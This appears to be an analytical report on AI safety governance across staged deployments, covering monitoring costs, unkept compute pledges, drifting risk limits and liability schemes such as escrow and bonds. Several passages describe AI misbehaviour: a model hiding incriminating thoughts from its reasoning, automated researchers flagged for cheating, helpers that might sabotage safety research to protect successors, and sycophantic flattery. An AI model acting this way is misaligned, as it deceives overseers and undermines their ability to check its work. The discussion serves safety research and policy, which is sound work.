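In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring requires compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run a model rather than train it). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. The percentage varies a lot between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, so it should not be read as a surcharge on customers.

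Monitoring is a running cost. A developer that runs ten times as many agents needs about ten times as much monitoring to watch each one as closely as before. If the next model is better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, as Astra was, the same 20% provides less protection. So a developer can spend more on monitoring at every stage and still lose its lead.

OpenAI made the best-known promise to fund safety research in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI smarter than all humans combined. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, which did this research, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's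 requests for more compute between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledge would have lost value over time because it was based on the company's compute in 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew as fast, the team would have had less than 1% of the total by the fourth year, even on the most generous reading of the pledge, in which the team received 20% of the 2023 amount every year. To keep up with the hazard, such a pledge would have to grow with the company.

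More recently, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that safety used about 6% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Research led by AI used about 12%. For comparison, Gan mentions that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

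Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to You. Only part of that was for research, so 6% of research compute would have cost less than about $600 million. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. The 6% may therefore understate the company's effort, and it does not show whether safeguards are catching up with the hazards.

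Outsiders could at least check whether a company spends what it promised on safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures of compute use, verified by an independent auditor. In its example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, including safety. With quarterly reports like this, outsiders would have known within months that OpenAI was not keeping its pledge.

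The auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research, because companies have an incentive to relabel their work. This would discourage some useful safety research, but a looser definition would let a company meet its target without doing any more safety research.

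### Letting each generation make the next one safe

Human review is in short supply, as is compute. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards can improve along with capabilities.

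*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, March 2025) sets out a general version of this plan. It describes two competing feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up the creation of still better AI. In the second, better AI can speed up safety research, make risks easier to assess and help people restrain development when they need to. The aim is to make the second loop strong enough to keep the first in check. For this to work, some generation of models has to be useful for safety research before it is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. People also have to be able to tell whether its research is right, and the developer has to give it enough time and compute before building the next generation.

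One reviewer on the Alignment Forum complained that *AI for AI safety* sorts people's worries about the idea better than it describes the problems the plan would face. Researchers have since tested parts of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI models worked on correcting known kinds of misbehaviour in other models. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its score on an automated alignment test close to that of the production version. Giving the AI models doing the research a direction chosen by humans did not improve their best results.

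This is good evidence that AI labour can strengthen some safeguards. But the AI researchers were working towards a score, which they can't do where no good test exists. That is a serious limit for staged deployment, because the failures that matter most are rare and hard to test for. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 research attempts (2.4%) for cheating, although none of the confirmed cases were among the reported methods.

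AI may speed up capability research more than safety work, because capability research usually has clearer scores to aim for. The study itself raises the concern that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Even equal help would hurt a developer whose safeguards already grow more slowly than the hazard. Suppose AI doubles the pace of both in the earlier example, so that each stage brings two stages' worth of growth. Safeguards then grow 44% per stage and hazard 69%, and the safeguards' lead lasts two stages instead of five. If AI doubled the pace of hazard growth, it would have to speed up safety work almost threefold to keep the lead from shrinking. Such a doubling is realistic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's latest estimate as showing that Anthropic's progress has already sped up by at least that much.

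However, doing safety research without AI would be worse unless everyone also stopped using AI to improve capabilities. With safeguards still growing 20% and hazard 69%, the lead would last a single stage. This supports Carlsmith's argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem. The developer can also direct more of that labour to safety by giving safety teams first use of each new model or a larger share of the compute.

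The prospect of better AI helpers rarely justifies delaying safety work. In Gan's model, increasing safety research's compute relative to customers' over the 18 months could make sense only if the research became more than three times as productive during that period.

Trusting the helpers' work is a harder problem. A model with goals of its own might deliberately produce flawed safety research, perhaps to protect a successor that shares those goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test for this, in which testers give a model research tasks as if it were an assistant inside an AI company. They vary whether the tasks concern safety or ordinary improvements, and whether the model faces replacement, to see if it does worse work when it might have a motive to. A common weakness of such tests is that the model may recognise them.

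Honest helpers could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents prepare the safety case for each new generation of agents, and argues that the safety case could be catastrophically wrong even without sabotage. The agents' mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. If the new agents will also do safety research, the safety case has to show that people can assess that research too. An error at one stage can therefore spread to later ones. If each generation had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

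Developers can reduce both dangers by treating the helper as untrusted. Researchers in AI control test monitoring methods against models playing a misaligned AI, to see whether the methods would catch real sabotage. People can also repeat some of the helper's experiments themselves. Checking 300 results at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted result if the helper had corrupted 1 in 100, but only a 3% chance if it had corrupted just the one result in 10,000 on which the next gate depended. People should therefore check the decisive results first, and a developer should not count a helper's work towards the next stage's safeguards until someone has done so.

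## How limits loosen from stage to stage

A developer can fund its safeguards, check them carefully and still accept more risk at every stage, because its risk limit can rise. Companies sometimes raise the limit openly. More often it rises without a decision, as people start comparing the risk with something worse or stop reacting to an alarm they have heard before.

### A baseline that moves

*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what already exists, including rivals' systems. It is easier to measure than total risk and often the right thing to consider, because withholding a model protects nobody if a free one can already do everything harmful that it can.

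Limits loosen when each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and the rules allow any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points, an increase everyone regards as negligible. If ten releases each add 0.5 points, all ten are allowed, and the yearly risk rises to 6%.

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Within 0.5 points of the current level? | Within 2 points of the starting level? |
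|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3% | 3.5% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 5.5% | 6% | Yes | No |

All ten releases pass, and the yearly risk rises from 1% to 6%. With one release at the start of each year, the chance of a catastrophe over the decade is about 32%, compared with less than 10% if the yearly risk had stayed at 1%. A limit of 2 percentage points above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release.

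The risk can grow even faster if people judge whether an increase is "negligible" relative to the existing risk. If each release may add a fifth to the current level, a yearly risk of 1% grows to 6.2% after ten releases and 38% after twenty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this kind of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline.

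*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

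These restrictions matter, because nobody could start a race to the bottom if every developer kept its safeguards stronger than its rivals'. But a single developer without such a rule can start one, and the others may then lower their safeguards to almost the same level. The condition on overall risk could also allow the 0.5 points in the example, because OpenAI compares the risk with that of a world in which the rival's system already exists, and counts only a "meaningful" increase.

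Anthropic's clause on rivals has become broader. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and after consulting the government. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument.

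The July policy also restricts when Anthropic can justify going ahead by arguing that a model adds little risk beyond that of models rivals have already released. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

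A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's may add more risk than it expects. Williams and colleagues point out that the developer can't easily judge the rival's safeguards from outside, and that attackers may not know about the rival's model or may gain more from using both. Accidents depend on how many people use unsafe models, so a second unsafe model exposes more people. The risk of losing control also adds up across models.

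European transport regulators also require a new system to carry no more risk than the existing state of the art, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model joins those already in use, so its risk adds to theirs.

The remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the one in OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Someone also has to add up the risks across models, because ten models that each carry a separate 0.5-point risk would all pass a comparison with 2021 if developers examined them one at a time.

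### Warnings that become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The design allowed no hot-gas damage to these seals. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the ring still had enough margin, and the flights continued. When later flights came back with more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for each flight that followed.

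The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. They formally reviewed each problem and officially decided to accept the risk. A developer can likewise hold a careful review at every gate and still accept more risk each time.

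Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected the claim that the seals had a safety factor of three, which was based on the damage having reached only a third of the way through. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. The 24 earlier flights without an accident were also weak evidence of safety. They showed, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 12% per flight.

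OpenAI did something partly similar before the Hugging Face break-in, when it restarted its tests after a repair that did not hold. But there are several objections to applying Vaughan's idea to AI. Shuttle engineers had a written standard for the seals, whereas nobody has specified most of what a language model should do, so it is often unclear what counts as deviance. Every complex system also produces many anomalies, most of them harmless, and people tend to use Vaughan's term only after a disaster. Finally, the same type of joint flew on every shuttle, while an AI developer may replace a faulty model within months.

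The first objection is weak where a developer has set a definite boundary, such as keeping test agents off the internet. The second is more serious, because a developer that stopped for every oddity could never finish a test. Even if a new model removes an old fault, staff who have learned to ignore an alarm may keep ignoring it. OpenAI paused some training and expanded its monitoring after the break-in, which also weakens a simple comparison with Challenger.

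Risk ratings can drift upward even when a company reports them openly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic's rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in its first report to "low" in its second. Anthropic's policy sets no limit that this increase could exceed, and the next report can use "low" as its baseline.

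Outside reviewers may be less used to the alarms. METR (2026) found that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviewing the second report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

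To prevent this kind of drift, a developer can write down before a stage which events will count as warnings and what it will do about each. It should compare any later anomaly with the original standard, not with the last anomaly it accepted. To keep accepted anomalies from accumulating, each acceptance should also expire on a set date, after which staff must make the case for it again or stop.

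### Evidence promised for later

A limit can also loosen on the condition that the developer gathers more evidence afterwards. Under accelerated approval, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that it will probably help patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm that it does.

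Once the drug is on sale, the company earns money whether or not those trials finish, and a bad result could end the sales. In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 10.

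Even a failed trial may not end an approval quickly. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial with about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. But accelerated approval has also given people with HIV and cancer effective drugs years earlier, so abolishing it would have led to deaths.

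Congress kept the system in December 2022 but tightened the rules for the trials that companies promise to run. The FDA may now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include target dates, and the company must report progress about every six months. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not carry out the trial diligently or the trial fails.

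AI companies have also promised to do some work later. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

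Anthropic withdrew one such promise before it came due. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. According to its policy's changelog, it dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it activated ASL-3, and under the original promise it would have needed tests ready for ASL-4. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the timing meant that outsiders never saw those tests.

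Developers can keep promises with deadlines. Anthropic, for example, met its goal of matching its bug bounty hunters almost three months early. But AI gates lack the second half of the FDA's reform, a consequence for breaking such promises. A developer could approve each stage for only six months, so that the stage would have to end if the promised evidence had not arrived by then.

### Stages that nobody can undo

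A developer that discovers a danger can tighten limits only if it still controls access to the model. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Theft or a leak has the same result, even though the developer didn't decide to publish. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

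Suppose a developer learns, a year after releasing a model, that it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it, and the total risk is 1%. If the weights are public and people keep using them for 20 years, the total is about 18%. Better defences or a move to newer models could lower this, but the developer no longer controls the outcome. An irreversible release also permanently raises the baseline for later ones, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls judging each open model against the last a "slippery slope".

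Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore count the risk over the whole time people may use them, and leave a larger safety margin than for a hosted model. The tests also have to account for what people can do with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can train away a model's protections after release, so comparing the model with existing ones on release day does not settle how much harm it could do. The framework recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed ones. Monitoring after release can reveal misuse, but the developer can't recall the weights.

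Hosted models can become hard to withdraw because people depend on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and reversed it within days. Removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had used it for more than a year. Many had grown attached to its manner or built their work around it. They protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

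OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so restoring it doesn't show that the company would have restored a model it thought dangerous. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a company can withdraw a very widely used model within hours if a government forces it to. But the protests show that withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer people have used it. Developers can make withdrawal easier by announcing an end date at launch, keeping an older model ready to take over, and practising the switch.

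### Pressure on the people at the gate

Money already spent on training a model is gone whether or not the company releases it, so it should not affect the decision. But people find such costs hard to ignore. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes an experiment in which a theatre gave randomly chosen buyers of season tickets a discount. Those who had paid the full price went to more plays during the first half of the season. If each new model costs more to train than the last, the pressure to release it because of the money spent grows from stage to stage, and the legitimate commercial reason to release it grows too, because customers and investors expect more.

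On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. NASA officials objected. A senior manager at Thiokol then told its head of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat", and Thiokol approved the launch. Vaughan argues that pressure to keep to the schedule had long shaped how the managers judged technical evidence, and that they did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. Replacing them with more honest people might therefore have changed little.

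Such pressure is hard to see from outside an AI company. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. Neither report proves that commercial pressure changed a decision, since better tools can shorten a review and a reorganised team can still do its job.

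The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, because its leaders have cited competition as a reason for changing the rules. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict limit can therefore distort the evidence if the people who measure the danger also bear the burden of responding to it.

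The remedy is to separate those roles. In Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the chief executive also answers for the company's growth. The policy makes it harder for them to hide a weak case, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. But neither the employees nor the outside firm can stop the company from moving to the next stage. A developer could also reduce the pressure by waiting until the model has passed to announce a launch date, and by committing money for the next stage in instalments.

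### When a limit should rise

Some limits should be loosened. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for experiments that moved genes between species, because scientists feared creating new diseases. The NIH expected to revise them as evidence came in. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice. From 1979 the NIH relaxed many of the rules but kept strict controls on some experiments, such as those with genes for powerful toxins. Keeping the original limits would have slowed useful medical research without making anyone much safer.

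Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 when it changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently. It had decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards, so it made them a trigger for further testing instead.

Larger benefits can also justify more risk. US regulators kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with mandatory pregnancy testing and contraception for women who could become pregnant. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but doctors had found an important use for it and a way to control the danger.

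Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring similarly large benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. These benefits are a reason to weigh the harm of delay when setting a limit. But most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the release, unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous treatment. Larger benefits also do not change the probability of catastrophe. If a developer raises its total limit from 1% to 2% because the benefits have grown, it should present this as a new and riskier promise.

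### A test for revisions

A decision to loosen a limit is more likely to be justified if the developer set the rule for revising the limit beforehand and the same rule can also tighten it. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them. A rule that can only loosen the limit will do so even when nothing has changed.

A limit can loosen through chance alone if the developer acts only on suggestions to raise it. Suppose a 1% limit is reviewed ten times, and random error makes each review equally likely to suggest raising or lowering it by 0.2 percentage points. If the developer acts on every suggestion, the limit stays at 1% on average. If it acts only on suggestions to raise the limit, it will accept about five of them, and the limit will end up at about 2%.

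| Revision | Was the rule fixed beforehand? | Can it also tighten the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH rules on moving genes, from 1976 | Partly: the NIH planned regular reviews | Yes |
| FDA accelerated approval, since 2022 | Yes, with conditions for each trial | Yes, by withdrawing the drug |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Yes, with stated conditions | No |
| Anthropic's clauses on rivals, 2026 | Yes, for stated situations | Yes, if it leads or its rivals are careful |
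| Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Only who had to approve it | Yes, but nothing requires it |
| OpenAI's stricter training rules, August 2026 | No | Yes, and they did |

OpenAI's clause on rivals fails the second part of the test because it has no counterpart that strengthens safeguards when a rival does better. Anthropic's policy has one, which requires the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, although it need not delay a release. OpenAI's stricter training rules fail the first part. This matters less for a change that reduces risk, but a company can drop an improvised rule as easily as it adopted it.

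Anthropic specifies a procedure for changing the policy itself, but not the evidence that would justify a change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it no later than the day it takes effect. In July 2026, Anthropic used this procedure to clarify its threshold for AI research. Steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The reasoning is sound, because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. Anthropic also announced four months later that it had reached the threshold anyway. But outsiders had no earlier rule for judging the change. The company has gone further for its safety goals, promising to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

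The test works only if the old and new limits use the same scale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. This may not be a loosening, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new High level describes a model's abilities before safeguards are applied. A High model with excellent safeguards might have passed the old rule too. OpenAI would have had to rate the same models under both versions to show whether its limit had risen.

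A rule that allows limits to be tightened may never lead to any tightening. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, ten loosenings in a row would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. The evidence may have supported loosening each time, as it largely did for the NIH, but then the developer should be able to name the experiments that provided it.

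## Escrow, bonds and insurance for each stage

A developer is more likely to keep to a limit if breaking it costs money. The courts already provide some of this pressure, because a company that harms people usually has to compensate them. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the pressure fails when the possible harm is very large.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets plans a stage that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million would cut that chance to 0.5%. This would save society an expected $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), so the precaution is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the precaution would save the developer an expected $10 million, and a developer that cares only about money would not buy it.

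Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it can't pay all the damages it owes. Victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. For a sense of scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic.

The developer in the example would buy the precaution if it had more than $6 billion at stake, so a $10 billion deposit that it would forfeit after a catastrophe changes its decision. Insurance for the full $10 billion does too, provided that the insurer can verify the precaution and lowers the premium by the $50 million it saves. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, the premium stays the same, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than before because the insurance now covers its own $2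 billion.

### Who pays, and when

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a deposit of this kind in 1990 for businesses whose environmental effects were uncertain. Before starting, a company would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. The money would earn interest in escrow, and the company would get it back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. The deposit would pay for any damage that did occur. This puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it a reason to fund research, because better evidence could help it recover its money.

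Few AI developers could set aside enough of their own money, so later proposals would raise it from investors. A developer would sell *AI risk bonds*, and the investors' money would sit in escrow for the life of the bond. If an event described in the bond occurred, the money would go to victims. Otherwise, investors would get it back with a generous return. The developer would write the description, and supporters expect investors to demand a higher return if it is vague or too narrow. That is doubtful for a narrow description, which should suit investors because their money would almost never go to victims.

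AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, estimates prices for a similar instrument, modelled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer would pay investors a yearly fee that rose or fell with an independent score of its safety practices. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk, so the fee would be 10 to 14% of the cover. If five leading developers paid about $10 million each, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

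In the example, the initial amount of cover is too small to change the developer's decision. Suppose the 1% risk is yearly, and the developer has $500 million of cover to itself at the same markup. Halving the risk would lower its fee by at most $17.5 million. The precaution would also save $10 million on the developer's own assets, for a total of at most $27.5 million, which is less than the $30 million cost. With $3 billion of cover, the fee alone would fall by at least $75 million, so the developer would buy the precaution.

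Friedman proposes making other developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, with larger shares for those whose activities are riskier. In the example, the rest of the industry would owe the remaining $8 billion. The precaution would save those companies an expected $40 million, so they would gain even if they paid for it themselves. Friedman hopes they would monitor one another and agree on common safety practices. But a developer might become more careless if its rivals shared the bill, so Friedman's simplest version makes rivals pay only after the responsible company has nothing left. American nuclear operators have a comparable arrangement. Each plant carries private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all of them contribute, for a total of about $16 billion.

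The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states published in July 2026, would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. They would not have to prove negligence, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously. Each developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full damage. But the bill requires no deposit or insurance, so the developer in the example would still have only $2 billion to lose. For models with public weights, the bill covers only harm that occurs within five years of release. If such a model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe a year for 20 years, about three quarters of the total risk would fall outside that period.

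| Instrument | Who provides the money | What triggers payment | What happens if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costanza and Perrings's bond | The company, beforehand | Environmental damage | The company gets the deposit back as evidence improves |
| AI risk bond | Investors, beforehand | An event that the developer defines | Investors get their money back with a return |
| AI catastrophe bond | Investors, beforehand, for a yearly fee | A measured event, a court ruling or industry-wide losses | Investors get their money back and keep the fees |
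| Shared residual liability | Other developers, afterwards | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay, or another set level | Nobody pays |
| Model bill | The developers responsible, afterwards | For example, 100 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage | Nobody pays |

### Why liability works better after a test

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models how liability combines with staged release. In the model, a developer chooses how novel a system to build, can test it on a few users, and then decides whether to release it to everyone. The more novel the system, the less certain its effects on other people. The developer is liable for harm, but only up to its revenue.

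An example shows why the test matters. Suppose a system is worth $2 billion to its users, the developer can charge them that full amount, and the system has a 10% chance of causing $30 billion of harm. Releasing it untested would cause an expected $3 billion of harm, more than the system is worth. But the developer has only a 10% chance of losing its $2 billion, so it expects to keep $1.8 billion and releases the system.

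Now suppose a test first shows whether the system is harmful. A developer with a harmful system would have to hand over the entire $2 billion, so it has nothing to gain from a release. In the model it also suffers from the harm like everyone else, so it withdraws the system. Limited liability is therefore enough to produce the right decision after a test, but not before one.

In the model, combining mandatory testing with limited liability gives the best outcome for society whenever testing is worthwhile. Testing every system would waste some time on those safe enough to release at once, but Guerreiro and colleagues consider this a small loss because a test is short compared with the time a system is in use. Regulatory approval without liability does worse, because developers still choose to build systems that are too risky.

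This result assumes that a test reveals the harm perfectly and puts almost nobody at risk. Those assumptions may roughly hold for a system that annoys or misleads its users every day, but not for rare catastrophes, which a small stage will probably miss.

In a later version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop this assumption and consider that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, by an amount regulators can't observe. Liability then fails even without a cap. If the developer in the first example believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would expect the precaution to save only $5 million, even with $10 billion on deposit. The best policy in this version is for a regulator to limit the number of first users, then use the evidence to decide whether to allow a wider release. This version assumes the system has already been designed, so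 it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that approval alone lets developers build systems that are too risky.

Developers may be too optimistic about their own risk, which is a reason to prefer cover from an outside insurer or investor to a developer's own deposit. An insurer or investor who thinks the risk is 1% will charge based on that estimate, whatever the developer believes.

### A deposit for each stage

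The scheme described here combines these parts so that each stage has its own deposit. None of the proposals above sets it out in full. Costanza and Perrings's bond comes closest, but it does not tie the deposit to a series of increasingly large releases.

1. Before each gate, assessors whom the developer does not choose estimate the largest harm that the next stage could plausibly cause.
2. The developer places that amount in escrow, from its own money, investors' money or both. The gate cannot open until the money is there.
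3. If the stage causes harm, the escrow agent pays the victims. A warning costs the developer part of the deposit, on a scale fixed beforehand.
4. After the stage, the money stays in escrow for a further period, because some harms appear late. Outside investigators then check whether any harm or warning went unreported.
5. If they find none, the money goes back to whoever provided it. The next stage needs a deposit based on its own possible harm.

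The fifth step contains two decisions. Returning the old deposit requires only evidence that the last stage did no harm, but setting a smaller deposit for the next stage requires evidence about how much harm that stage could do. An uneventful trial with a few users provides little of that evidence.

If an earlier group keeps using the system, the money that covers its use has to stay in escrow too. Otherwise the same dollars would back two risks at once.

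Even a deposit that covers all the potential harm puts a price on risk without limiting it. If a stage has a 3% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the developer expects to lose $300 million from its deposit, but it will still go ahead if it expects to earn $1 billion. A bounded-risk scheme therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe, however large the deposit.

### How returned money can back a larger risk

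Under this scheme, each safe stage helps fund a riskier one if the developer simply moves the returned deposit to the next stage. Suppose that releasing a model to 200 security teams could cause $1 billion of harm, releasing it to 50,000 programmers could cause $10 billion, and releasing it to the public could cause $100 billion. The developer, which has little else to lose, deposits $1 billion for the first release. After each safe stage it gets the deposit back and doubles it from its earnings, so it deposits $2 billion for the second release and $4 billion for the third.

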